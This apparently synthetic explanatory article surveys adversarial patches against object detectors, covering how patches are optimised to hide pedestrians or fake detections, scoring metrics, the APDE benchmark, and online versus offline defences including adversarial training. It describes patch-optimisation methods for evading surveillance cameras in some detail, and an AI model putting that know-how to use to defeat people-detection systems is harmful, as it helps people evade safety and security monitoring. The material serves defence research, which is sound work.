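# Online and offline defences for object detectors against adversarial patches: what each can and cannot guarantee

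## Object detectors, adversarial patches and how defences are scored

An object detector is a program, nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and reports which objects are in it and where. Surveillance systems use detectors to find people, and self-driving cars use them to find pedestrians, traffic lights and road signs. An adversarial patch is a pattern computed to make a detector fail. A person can go undetected by holding a patch on a sheet of cardboard in front of their chest. Other patches make the detector report a person or a road sign where there is none. People can usually see the patch, but that doesn't help when nobody is watching the camera feed. Researchers have proposed many defences, a few of them with proofs, which differ in when they act and in what their designers must know about the attack.

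### What a detector outputs

Given an image $x$, a detector $f$ returns a list of candidate detections. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, write the list as $f(x)=\{(B_n, Y_n, c_n)\}_{n=1}^{N}$, where $B_n$ is the $n$-th box, $Y_n$ its class (such as person, car or dog), $c_n$ a confidence score between 0 and 1, and $N$ the number of candidates. The system then ignores candidates with confidence below a threshold, typically around 0.5. An attacker can therefore hide a person by lowering the confidence from, say, 0.9 to 0.4, even if the detector still lists the person as a candidate.

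YOLOv2, a fast detector that many patch papers attack, reduces the image to a grid 32 times coarser than the original and makes five predictions for each grid cell (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019, *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*). Each prediction contains the position and size of a box, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains any object) and a score for every class. An image of 416 by 416 pixels therefore yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidates, many of them for the same object. Where two boxes overlap heavily, a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the one with the higher confidence score and deletes the other.

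YOLOv2 is a one-stage detector, which predicts both boxes and classes in a single pass through the network. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each region. Transformer detectors use self-attention, which lets the network relate distant parts of the image directly. DDETR, the transformer detector relevant here, also predicts boxes and classes in one stage. Because of these differences, a patch computed against one design may have little effect on another, and a defence that relies on the internal components of one design may not be applicable to others.

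### How an attacker computes a patch

The method is ordinary neural-network training with the roles swapped. In training, the images stay fixed and the network's weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the pixels of the patch change. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, give the general objective, which reads as follows once the average over random placements stands in it explicitly:

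$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\ t\sim T}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(A(x,\delta,t)),\,y\big)\big]+\lambda\,L_{tv}(\delta)$$

- $\delta$ is the patch, a small block of pixels, and $\delta^{*}$ is the best patch found.
- $x$ is an image from a collection $X$, and $y$ is the correct answer for it.
- $t$ is a random transformation from a set $T$: a rotation, a change of size or brightness, a shift.
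- $A$ is the step that transforms the patch and pastes it into the image.
- $f$ is the detector, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that is low when the detector fails in the way the attacker wants. For a patch that hides people, $\mathcal{L}$ is typically the confidence of the detections.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and transformations.
- $L_{tv}$, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the attacker favours a smooth patch.

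A pattern that fools the detector in only one photograph is of little use to someone who is moving around, so the attacker looks for a single pattern that works on average across many photographs, angles and sizes.

*Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) gives the core of the pasting step as $x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta$, where $m$ is used here for the paper's mask. The mask is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The attacker can set the pixels inside the mask to any colour but leaves the rest unchanged, whereas the older kind of adversarial example alters every pixel in the image by an amount too small to notice.

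Thys and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to do this for people, who vary far more in appearance than the stop signs of earlier attacks. They ran YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians and pasted the current patch onto the centre of each person found, rotating it by up to 20 degrees either way, randomly varying its size, brightness and contrast, and adding noise. Then they ran the detector on the patched image, took the highest objectness score, and used backpropagation to find how to change the patch's pixels to lower that score. Their loss also penalised colours that a printer cannot produce.

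At a confidence threshold of 0.4, the detector found 26.46% of the people it had found before the finished patch was added. With a square of random noise in the same place, it found 87.14%, so covering part of the torso accounts for about 13 points of the drop and the optimisation accounts for the rest. The choice of loss also mattered a great deal, since a patch trained to lower only the "person" class score left 77.58%. A patch trained to lower the product of the class and objectness scores came to look like a teddy bear, and Thys and colleagues expected such patches to work less well on detectors that had never learned the teddy bear class.

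Yan and colleagues argue that if an attack targets only confidence, the rest of the detector can compensate. Their loss also rewards moving boxes away from the person and changing the overlaps between boxes so that non-maximum suppression deletes more of them.

### Scores

The percentages from Thys and colleagues are recall, the share of the objects present that the detector finds. Recall does not count false alarms, so a detector that drew boxes everywhere would score highly. Average precision (AP) therefore combines recall with precision, the share of reported boxes that are right.

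Whether a detector's box counts as correct depends on its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a person fills a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the detector's box is 40 pixels too far to the right, the IoU drops to 12,000/28,000, or 0.43. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the first box counts as a hit. The second counts as a false alarm, and the person counts as missed.

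To get AP, one sorts all detections by confidence, works out precision and recall after each one going down the list, and takes the area under the resulting curve. Say there are four people in the test images and the detector reports four boxes:

| Confidence | Hit? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 0.80 | no | 2/3 | 2/4 |
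| 0.70 | yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75. The standard calculation smooths out the dip to 2/3. The detector never finds the fourth person, so the last quarter of the recall range adds nothing. AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.69, or 69 on the percentage scale that papers mostly use.

If all four people wear a patch and only the false alarm at 0.80 and one true detection at 0.60 remain, precision is 1/2 at a recall of 1/4, and AP falls to 0.125.

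Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked objects on which the attack achieves its aim. In the example, the detector misses three of the four people, so the ASR is 75%. But it already missed one of them before anybody wore a patch. If we count only the three people it originally detected, the attack succeeded on two, and the ASR is 67%. Both definitions are reasonable, and ASR figures from different papers can differ for this reason alone.

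AP can also stay the same while ASR rises, because AP depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If a patch halved every score in the table, AP would remain 0.69, provided that the evaluation counts low-scoring boxes, but a camera system with a threshold of 0.5 would miss everyone.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. Work on hiding people mostly reports AP for the "person" class alone. In AP@0.5, 0.5 is the IoU cut-off. *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms* lists the main score of COCO, a large public collection of labelled photographs, as an average over cut-offs from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. This is stricter than AP@0.5, so the same detector gets a lower number. A defence can also do harm when there is no attack, so a useful comparison gives the detector's score on images without a patch, with the defence switched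 on and off. This score is called clean performance, or benign performance in some papers.

### Kinds of patch and kinds of attacker

A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object, such as a person. An appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there, of a class the attacker chooses. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) built both and reported success rates of up to 92.4% against YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, with the camera between 1 and 25 metres away. Their appearing patch nests one pattern inside another, so that one works from a distance and the other from close up. The survey *From Vulnerability to Robustness* (2025) calls the two aims vanishing and fabrication, and adds misclassification, where the box stays and only the label changes. When AP counts patches reported as people, a high score means that an appearing attack is succeeding, which reverses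 the usual reading of AP.

Patches also differ in how they look. If the attacker starts from noise and adjusts the pixels freely to optimise the loss, the patch becomes an irregular pattern that looks nothing like a photograph. A naturalistic patch comes from a generative model, a network that has learned to produce realistic pictures. The attacker adjusts the latent vector, the list of numbers from which the model makes its picture, until the picture looks like a dog, for example, and still disturbs the detector. GNAP does this with a generative adversarial network and DM-NAP with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion.

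Patches designed to look natural tend to be weaker attacks. In a comparison by Zheng and colleagues with no defence running, detectors kept a person AP of 73 under GNAP and 71 under DM-NAP, both naturalistic attacks, compared with 34 to 44 under three attacks that do not aim for a natural look. When a defence is tested against naturalistic patches, a high AP may therefore be due more to the weak patch than to the defence.

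Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the detector's architecture and weights and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker has neither, and can either send the detector many trial images and observe its outputs, or compute a patch on a different detector and hope that it also works on this one.

How well patches transfer depends heavily on the attack. Thys and colleagues reported that theirs did not transfer well from YOLOv2 to Faster R-CNN and suggested optimising against several detectors at once. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) trained patterns against such ensembles and measured transfer between detectors, datasets and object classes. Zhao and colleagues reported best-case success rates of 90% indoors and 72% outdoors on detectors they had not optimised against. Their appearing attack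 looked weaker in a later test, reported in the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. A patch computed for YOLOv2 reached an AP of 35 on YOLOv2, 23 on YOLOv3, 11 on Faster R-CNN and under 2 on Mask R-CNN, another two-stage detector.

All of this concerns what the attacker knows about the detector. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and optimises the patch against both, for instance by adding the defence's output to the loss $\mathcal{L}$. The two kinds of knowledge are easy to confuse, because a paper can truthfully report that its defence withstands white-box attacks even if the attacker knew all the detector's weights but didn't know a defence existed.

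### The APDE benchmark

For years, researchers chose their own attacks, patch sizes and placements for each defence paper, which made results hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues tested eleven defences on a common benchmark built around their Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation (APDE) dataset.

| Part | What it contains |
|---|---|
| 11 defences | SAC, PAD, Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard, LGS, Z-Mask, Jedi, DIFFender, NutNet; and, with proofs, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker |
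| 13 attacks | T-SEA (three variants), TC-EGA, TCA, AdvPatch, GNAP, DM-NAP, AdvCloak, AdvTshirt, AdvSticker, UPC, AA |
| 11 detectors | YOLOv2, v3, v4, v5 and v7, SSD, CenterNet, RetinaNet, DDETR; and the two-stage Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN |
| 94 patch types | eight attacks on all 11 detectors (88), plus six patches from the other five attacks |
| 94,000 images | 1,000 per patch type, each 416 × 416 pixels |

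The familiar attacks include Thys and colleagues' AdvPatch, Wu and colleagues' AdvCloak, and AA, the appearing attack of Zhao and colleagues. The count of thirteen slightly overstates the variety, since the three T-SEA variants differ only in the rule for updating the pixels, and TC-EGA and TCA come from one paper. The photographs come from the test sets of INRIA-Person, a pedestrian dataset, and COCO. For hiding attacks, the patch is placed on every labelled person in the image. For appearing attacks, a patch 30 to 80 pixels long is placed at a random spot in an image without people. Zheng and colleagues used 60% of the images for training defences and 40% for testing. When they retrained defences, they left AdvCloak, AdvTshirt and AA out of the training set to test the defences on unfamiliar patches.

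The benchmark reports AP@0.5 for "person", ASR, processing time per image, and how accurately a defence locates the patch. This last score is a pixel IoU, which is the number of pixels the defence correctly marks as patch, divided by the number that either are patch or are marked as patch. NmIoU averages the IoU over images. SmIoU adds up the pixel counts from all images before dividing, which gives large patches more weight.

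Without a defence, the eleven detectors average a person AP of 92.70 on clean images and 30.74 under the hiding attacks. YOLOv7 still scores 65.14 under attack, while DDETR scores only 4.56, although both score above 92 on clean images. A defence therefore has far more AP to recover on some detectors than on others.

Zheng and colleagues describe the white-box patches in their dataset as the worst case. That is fair for the detector, but the attacker computes these patches without accounting for any defence, so they also ran a separate set of adaptive attacks. They changed some of the defences to compare them on equal terms. LGS normally smooths suspicious regions, but in the benchmark it blanks them out, as other defences do. DIFFender's published code was incomplete, so they rebuilt part of it from the paper. A poor score for either defence may partly reflect these changes. The benchmark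 covers only people, not traffic signs or vehicles, which are more uniform and therefore present an attacker with a different task.

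## What online and offline mean for a patch defence

The eleven defences in the APDE benchmark protect a detector in quite different ways. Ad-YOLO trains the detector to recognise patches as a separate class, while LGS edits each image before passing it to an unchanged detector. These two approaches can be called offline and online. Engineers prepare an offline defence before deployment using knowledge of the attack, typically by retraining the detector on patched images. An online defence acts on every incoming image at inference time, whether or not the image has been attacked.

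The terms "online" and "offline" combine two distinctions. The first is whether a defence changes the detector before it goes into service or acts on each image afterwards. The second is whether the designers needed examples of adversarial patches to build the defence. Retraining the detector on patches happens before service and needs examples, while a filter designed without patches acts during service and needs none. A defence can also act during service but need examples to build, or change the detector beforehand without them.

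Four defences show the possible combinations. *KDAT* (Yerushalmi Levi, Grolman and colleagues) fine-tunes a detector on patched images. It also describes work by Saha and colleagues (2020), who changed the training loss so that the detector ignores an object's surroundings. SAC, from the benchmark, uses a separate network trained on patches to find and remove them in every image. *DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) regenerates every image with a diffusion model and is built without patches.

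| | Built with examples of adversarial patches | Built without such examples |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the detector before deployment | KDAT | The modified loss of Saha and colleagues |
| Acts on every image at inference time | SAC | DisPatch |

KDAT is an offline defence and DisPatch is an online one. SAC is a mix of the two because it runs on every input but was trained on known patches.

The cell for retraining without attack examples is the least familiar. Going by the description in *KDAT*, the method of Saha and colleagues fits it. The method needs no patches for retraining, but it assumes that an attacker's patch never sits on the object itself, which is false when someone holds a patch in front of their chest.

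The method may still help a little when patches sit on objects. The supplement to *AntiStyler*, a paper on an online defence, gives results from such a test for "Grad-Defense", which appears to be the same method, judging by the code the supplement cites. On Faster R-CNN, mAP under three attacks was between 16.6 and 23.0 without the defence and between 22.9 and 28.6 with it. Processing took 43.2 milliseconds per image either way, as one would expect if the defence acts only during training.

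### Names in use

Most authors sort defences by whether they apply at training or inference time. Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues separate defences that modify the training process to make the detector itself robust from those that modify the inference process by wrapping the original detector in something that blocks the attack. Ma and colleagues call the two groups training-level and inference-level defences. The training-level group includes retraining on adversarial examples and designing sturdier architectures, so it covers the whole top row of the table. Gittings (2021) calls a method for protecting detectors a "training-time defence".

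Ma and colleagues also divide inference-level defences into two kinds, both of them online. Rejecting defences raise an alarm when they detect a possible patch, while purifying defences repair the image and pass it on so the detector keeps working. *PAD* (2024) criticises DetectorGuard, an alarm-raising defence, because the system stops working for as long as the attack lasts.

Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024), in *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, sort defences by place rather than timing. In-situ protection is built into the detector, for example by training it on adversarial examples. Ex-situ protection sits outside the detector, usually as a step that cleans the image first. They study defences for drones, whose operators often use a detector that somebody else trained and then froze and compressed to fit a small onboard computer. Such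 an operator may have no practical way to retrain it. In-situ defences are nearly always offline and ex-situ defences online, because a component outside the detector can only work once there is an image to process.

Other schemes group defences differently from the table. *IPG* (2025) divides them into certified defences, detection and removal, and robust training. Zheng and colleagues separate certified from empirical defences, then divide the empirical ones into those that detect or segment patches, those that exploit prior knowledge of patches, and those that use generative models. Their scheme makes it hard to tell which defences rely on knowledge of patches, because it separates prior knowledge from segmentation, and a segmentation network may have learned everything it does from known patches.

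In *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) class both retraining and purification as "passive" defences because they work from a single view of the scene and make assumptions about the attacker's methods. Their own "active" defence, REIN-EAD, moves the camera to get a better view.

None of these schemes has categories called online and offline, and usage of the two words is unsettled. One reason may be that few surveys cover object detection. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) compares itself with ten earlier surveys and lists only one of them as covering detection.

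### Two other meanings of online and offline

In face recognition, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition*, use the words for what the attacker knows. Let $M$ be the recognition model, $M^{*}$ the same model with its defence, $x$ a clean photograph and $\epsilon$ the change that the attacker makes to it. The two kinds of test use these changes:

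$$\epsilon_{\text{off}}=\arg\max_{\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}_{M}(x+\epsilon),\qquad \epsilon_{\text{on}}=\arg\max_{\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}_{M^{*}}(x+\epsilon)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the attack succeeds. In an "offline defence" the attacker optimises against the model alone, without knowing that a defence exists. In an "online defence" the attacker optimises against the model and the defence together, which is an adaptive attack. The terms therefore describe how a defence is tested, and the same defence can have a score in both settings.

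The gap between the scores can be large. Ren and colleagues trained a forehead sticker to make 1,000 different people match one target person. With no defence, the sticker fooled the model on 74.4% of the faces. A defence based on adversarial training (offline, in the timing sense) cut this to 6.6% when the attacker did not know about it, but only to 48.5% when the attacker did. Their own filter, which processes each photograph before recognition (online, in the timing sense), had error rates of 2.4% and 7.2% in the same two cases. A reader who took "online" to mean "filters the image" would misunderstand half of these results.

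Yang and colleagues use "online" and "offline" to describe when the defender makes patches for training. In online adversarial training, the defender computes fresh patches as the model learns, to match its current weights. This takes a lot of computation, so Yang and colleagues generate a set of patches once, before training starts, and call the procedure offline adversarial patch approximation. Both methods use attack examples and take place before deployment. Online training is especially hard for object detectors. *IPG* calls it impractical to generate a new patch for every training iteration, because a patch can go in so many places relative to each object.

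### Cases that test the definitions

SAC leaves the detector's weights unchanged and runs on every image, so it has the same timing as DisPatch. But if a new patch looks nothing like the ones in its training data, SAC can fail for the same reason as a detector retrained on those patches. Pathak and colleagues raise this objection to filters of this kind, because their owners have to update them as attackers find new ways to make patches. SAC needs a category of its own because it shares at least part of the retrained detectors' weakness despite its different timing.

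The canary and woodpecker defence in *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) is also mixed. The defender makes two defensive patches in advance and uses them at inference time to probe an image for an attack. The paper assumes that the defender knows only one attack method, either AdvPatch or TC-EGA, and says that a useful defence has to withstand attacks its designers have never seen. One known attack gives the defender much less knowledge than a large collection of patches, but it is still an attack example.

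Some defences are also hard to classify by timing. *Defending Person Detection Against Adversarial Patch Attack by using Universal Defensive Frame* (2022) describes a border of pixels that the defender optimises once and then adds around every image. Nearly all the computation happens before deployment, and the border doesn't depend on the image. The defence still counts as online in timing because it leaves the detector's weights fixed and works only if the border is added to each image. The classification depends on when a defence acts, and most online defences need some preparation beforehand.

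Whether Ad-YOLO is an offline or a mixed defence depends on how it is used. The retrained detector can report people and patches side by side, with no separate step at inference time. In a comparison by Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, it took exactly as long per image as the undefended detector. For the benchmark, Zheng and colleagues instead turned its patch detections into a mask and blanked out the masked area, as they did for the other defences. Used this way, Ad-YOLO is a mixed defence, because it finds patches before the image reaches the detector under attack. Scores from the two set-ups therefore measure different defences, although both are called Ad-YOLO.

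#### AntiStyler's thresholds

AntiStyler masks the pixels that change most when it strips a random-noise style from an image. In the slides for their paper, Yankelev, Hofman and colleagues call it "fully agnostic" and say that it works without training and without any details of the detector, the patch or the attack in advance. The claim about training is right, since AntiStyler does not learn any weights from patches. The claim about prior information is too strong. AntiStyler has several settings, and its designers chose them separately for each dataset:

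| Dataset | Top-change filter, $\tau$ | Smoothing filter size | Final threshold | Attacks in the tuning images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.99 | 51 | 0.5 | PGD |
| INRIA-Person | 0.9575 | 5 | 0.6 | OBJ, P1, P2 |
| Superstore | 0.94 | 51 | 0.5 | not named |
| APRICOT | 0.99 | 5 | 0.1 | not named |

PGD is a standard way of optimising a patch step by step, OBJ is a printable patch of the kind that Thys and colleagues made, and P1 and P2 are naturalistic patches. If $\tau$ is the cut-off its name suggests, AntiStyler first flags the 1% of pixels that change most in a COCO image, but 6% in a Superstore image. The right value probably depends on how much of the image a patch tends to cover, which is information about the attack. The designers got at least some of this information from attacked images.

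AntiStyler can work on patches that were not used to tune it. The supplement to *AntiStyler* lists scores for nine patches on INRIA-Person, only three of which were in the tuning images. With Faster R-CNN as the detector, the defence raised the scores for those three by 36, 20 and 16 points. It raised the scores for two T-SEA patches, which played no part in the tuning, by 77 and 71 points, though these patches had also done far more damage and so left more to recover. Among the four naturalistic patches, scores rose by 20 and 16 points for the two in the tuning images and by 4 and 14 points for the other two. This could be a small effect of the tuning, but four patches are too few to tell.

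It is therefore reasonable to group AntiStyler with the online defences that use no attack examples, although whether it belongs there depends on the attack. A defence is attack-agnostic with respect to an attack if its designers built it without examples of that attack. On INRIA-Person, AntiStyler is attack-agnostic with respect to T-SEA but not OBJ. Someone who installs it on a new kind of camera may also need attacked images from that camera to choose the settings.

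#### A filter trained on ordinary textures

Pathak and colleagues trained a small network to restore drone photographs of vehicles. They covered part of each vehicle with a texture from a public collection and trained the network to reproduce the uncovered vehicle. The training data contained no adversarial patches. At inference time, the network processes every image and passes the restored version to the detector.

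Averaged over seven detectors, the filter lowered the attack success rate from 84% to 59%. Some of the remaining attacks succeed just because the patch covers the vehicle. A plain grey patch of the same size had a success rate of 53% without any defence, somewhat lower than the adversarial patch's rate with the filter.

The filter is attack-agnostic by the definition, since none of its training images contained the attack, but its designers did use some knowledge of the attack. They chose textures because adversarial patches tend to look like them, and they pasted them onto the vehicles with much the same random sizes, rotations and colour changes as the patches in their tests. They admit that the filter is likely to miss a pattern unlike its training textures. A filter trained on patches has a similar weakness, but the textures probably cover a wider range of patterns, and that range does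 not depend on any one attacker's method.

Jedi, another defence from the benchmark, needs even less. It looks for areas of high entropy, where pixel values are unusually varied and hard to predict. According to *PAD*, Jedi's users must know beforehand how entropy is distributed in clean images and in patches. PAD itself relies on two properties that its designers believe all patches share, and DisPatch relies on a patch looking different after a diffusion model redraws it. Every defence in the "without examples" column makes some assumption of this sort. The columns differ in whether the designers had to collect patches. An attacker can defeat a defence in either column by finding a patch that violates its assumption.

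### Attack-agnostic and detector-agnostic

Papers on online defences often claim that a defence is both detector-agnostic and attack-agnostic. A detector-agnostic defence can be used in front of any detector without retraining or access to the detector's weights. The term attack-agnostic concerns the patch rather than the detector.

The modified loss of Saha and colleagues is attack-agnostic because it needs no example patches, but it is not detector-agnostic, since every new detector must be retrained with it. *PAD* raises this problem about defences that modify specific models, which can work well on those models but can't be applied directly to other detectors.

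SAC learned from patches, so it is not attack-agnostic, but it only requires the detector to accept an image. Pathak and colleagues say that filters like SAC need patches made for one particular detector and must be retrained if the operator replaces that detector. But Yankelev and colleagues ran SAC's published weights in front of both Faster R-CNN and DETR, a transformer detector, and across three attacks mAP rose by 6 to 13 points on Faster R-CNN and by 4 to 8 points on DETR. So retraining is not strictly necessary, though SAC might do better with it.

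Some papers also use "agnostic" more loosely than this definition allows. Yang and colleagues describe REIN-EAD as adversary-agnostic because it does well against attacks that were not in its training, but they trained it on adversarial patches. It is therefore a mixed defence, and they measured how well it generalises. A defence designed without using any patches is attack-agnostic by construction, whether or not it works.

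A defence can depend on a detector's training data without touching the detector's weights. Ma and colleagues describe the diffusion model in DisPatch as off-the-shelf, but in their threat model they assume that the defender has the detector's clean training data and trains the diffusion model on it. They consider this realistic because the company that built the detector would often supply the defence as well. Pathak and colleagues also trained their texture-trained filter on the same collection of drone photographs as all seven detectors. Either defence would run in front of a detector trained on other images, such as X-rays of luggage, but it would have learned what is normal from the wrong kind of image, and might be of no use until it was trained on the new ones.

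## Offline defences that retrain the detector

In adversarial training, the defender pastes existing adversarial patches into the training images and leaves the correct labels unchanged. A person holding a patch is still labelled "person", and training adjusts the weights until the detector predicts that label despite the patch. Most offline defences are a version of this method. Its main difficulty is that every change to the weights also changes which patch does the most damage.

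### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, write adversarial training against patches as two nested optimisations, which look like this in the notation used so far:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\odot m\|_{\infty}\le\beta}\ \mathcal{L}_{d}\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta\odot m),\,y\big)\Big]$$

- $\theta$ stands for the detector's weights.
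- $\mathcal{L}_{d}$ is the detector's ordinary training loss, which is high when boxes or classes are wrong.
- $\delta$ is the patch and $m$ the mask, as before, except that here the patch is added to the pixels underneath.
- $\beta$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a $\beta$ of 1 allows any colour.

The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the worst patch for the current weights, and the defender solves the outer minimisation by finding weights that keep the loss low even with that patch in the image.

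This formula gives every image its own patch, but a printed patch looks the same in every photograph. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, therefore move the maximisation outside the average:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,t}\big[\mathcal{L}_{d}\big(f_{\theta}(A(x,\delta,t)),\,y\big)\big]$$

A patch tailored to each image does at least as much damage as one patch shared by all of them, so the first formula describes the stronger attacker. But the shared patch is harder to compute, because the attacker has to average its effect over many images. In principle, the defender has to repeat this search after every update of the weights. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) needed about 3.5 hours on a fast graphics card to optimise one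 patch. At that rate, in a training run of 100,000 updates with a new patch for each, computing the patches alone would take about 40 years.

Practical methods take shortcuts. A single update changes the detector's weights only slightly, so a patch made for the old weights is a good starting point for the new ones. Metzen and colleagues therefore keep a set of stored patches. At each step they take one, improve it with a few gradient steps against the current weights, and train the detector on the result. They then move the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved one.

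This defence was tested on a YOLOv3 detector for traffic lights, with patches that covered only 0.45% of the image. Without a defence, the patches cut mAP from 41 to 9. Training with one stored patch and one gradient step per update raised mAP under attack to 17, and training with ten stored patches raised it to 27. Taking three gradient steps raised it to 35, and starting the stored patches from pieces of real photographs instead of noise raised it to 38. Variety among the training patches mattered about as much as the strength of each patch.

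Retraining a detector against patches takes more computation than retraining a classifier. A classifier gives one label to the whole image, so one patch per image is enough for training. A detector may face a patch on every pedestrian in a street scene, and each patch can go in many places. Li and colleagues counted the network passes different methods would need for one update. A method for classifiers by Rao, Stutz and Schiele tries $t$ positions for the patch before each of $k$ improvements to its pixels, which comes to $n \times k \times (1+t)$ passes for an image with $n$ objects. For ten people, ten improvements and four positions, that is 500 passes.

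Li and colleagues estimate that the method of Metzen and colleagues needs $n \times (p+1)$ passes, where $p$ is the number of stored patches tried. The estimate assumes a separate patch for every object, but the traffic-light test used one patch per image and placed it without regard to the objects.

Training can also go wrong if the patch always sits in the middle of a person's box and grows with the box, because the detector can then work out the box from the patch without learning to see the person behind it. To prevent this, Li and colleagues place their patches at random within the box. Bayer and colleagues warn that if too many people in the training images wear patches, the detector may learn to treat a patch as part of a person and report people who aren't there.

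### Retrained detectors in 2021

Like Metzen and colleagues, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse published a retrained detector in 2021. *Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* calls it the first training-time defence for detectors, though the traffic-light test makes that doubtful. They worked on appearing attacks and used a training setup like that of a generative adversarial network, with the detector in place of the usual discriminator. A generator network takes random numbers and a target class, such as "person", and produces a patch meant to make the detector report that class. Training alternates between improving the generator and teaching the detector to give the right answer on clean and patched images. Since the generator produces a new patch in a single pass, the defender doesn't have to optimise one from scratch at every step.

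The results depended heavily on whether the attacker made the patch before or after the detector was retrained. For the smaller of two versions of Faster R-CNN, patches optimised on the original detector cut its mAP to 3.9. The retrained detector scored 33.1 on the same patches, close to the 36.4 it scored with squares of random noise. But when Gittings and colleagues ran the attack again on the retrained detector, its mAP fell to 5.6, so an attacker who repeated the search could still find a patch that worked nearly as well as before. Patches made on the original detector by a different optimisation method, which gives them a different texture, also worked on the retrained detector, cutting its mAP to 9.7. Gittings and colleagues suspect that their generator did not produce enough different attacks. The larger version of Mask R-CNN did better against patches optimised on it, with an mAP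 of 14.9, up from 4.4.

Braunegg and colleagues instead trained a detector to recognise patches as a class of their own. They reported in *APRICOT* (2019), a collection of photographed patches, that a system can flag patches with or without prior knowledge of the attack. Gittings and colleagues don't count this as true adversarial training, because the patches stay fixed while the detector learns.

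*Adversarial YOLO* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2021) used the same idea to keep people detectable. YOLOv2 outputs $5+n$ numbers for each candidate box, where $n$ is the number of classes. The paper's detector, Ad-YOLO, adds one more, a score for "patch". The design relies on YOLOv2's ability to recognise overlapping objects.

To get varied patches, Ji and colleagues attacked YOLOv2, retrained it on the resulting patches and attacked it again, for three rounds of retraining. They attacked the original model and each of the three retrained versions five times, saving ten patches per attack, for a total of 200. They trained Ad-YOLO on 160 of these. It reached a person AP of 77.8 on people and patches it had not seen, against 79.7 on its training data. This is little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar attacks, since the held-out patches came from the same attack on the same four models.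 Ji and colleagues also describe Ad-YOLO as needing much less computation than adversarial training, although they needed three rounds of adversarial training to make its patches.

Ad-YOLO had a person AP of 80.3 against new patches optimised on it, compared with 33.9 for undefended YOLOv2 and 56 to 62 for the three models from the retraining rounds. But in a later test, Li and colleagues rebuilt Ad-YOLO on Faster R-CNN and attacked it with knowledge of the defence. It scored 39.0, hardly more than the undefended detector's 37.3.

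The change of detector and the choice of attack may each explain part of the difference. Ji and colleagues' attack lowers objectness regardless of class. Ad-YOLO treats the patch as an object too, so the attack may have been optimised partly to hide the patch. An attack that lowered only the "person" score might have worked better.

### PBCAT: patches and faint noise together

PBCAT is a training method for resisting both patches and adversarial textures, which are patterns that cover most of a person's clothing. Li and colleagues tested two of them. AdvTexture is a repeating pattern that works from many angles, and AdvCaT looks like camouflage. The method prepares each training image as follows:

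1. Each labelled object has a 50% chance of getting a patch. The others stay clean so that the detector does not lose accuracy on ordinary objects.
2. The patch goes at a random spot in the object's box, usually near the centre. Its side is about 0.28 times the diagonal of the box. For a person in a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high, that makes a square of 63 pixels, or a fifth of the box's area.
3. A grid divides the square into 64 sub-patches. The method computes how strongly the detector's loss responds to each pixel and keeps the 32 sub-patches with the strongest average response.
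4. Within those sub-patches, the pixels change in the direction that raises the loss, by at most 64/255 of the full range.
5. Every pixel in the image also changes in the direction that raises the loss, but by at most 4/255, which is too little for people to notice.

The complete change to the image is

$$\delta=\mathrm{Apply}(\delta_{p}\odot m,\,x)+\delta_{g}$$

where $\delta_p$ is the patch, $m$ the mask that keeps half of it, and $\delta_g$ the faint noise over the whole image.

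PBCAT saves time by using each backward pass to compute changes to both the detector's weights and the image's pixels. It goes over each batch of images eight times, updating the detector and strengthening the attack each time, and makes correspondingly fewer rounds through the dataset. Each update needs only one backward pass, however many people are in the image. Training Faster R-CNN this way took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, ten hours more than training it on faint noise alone.

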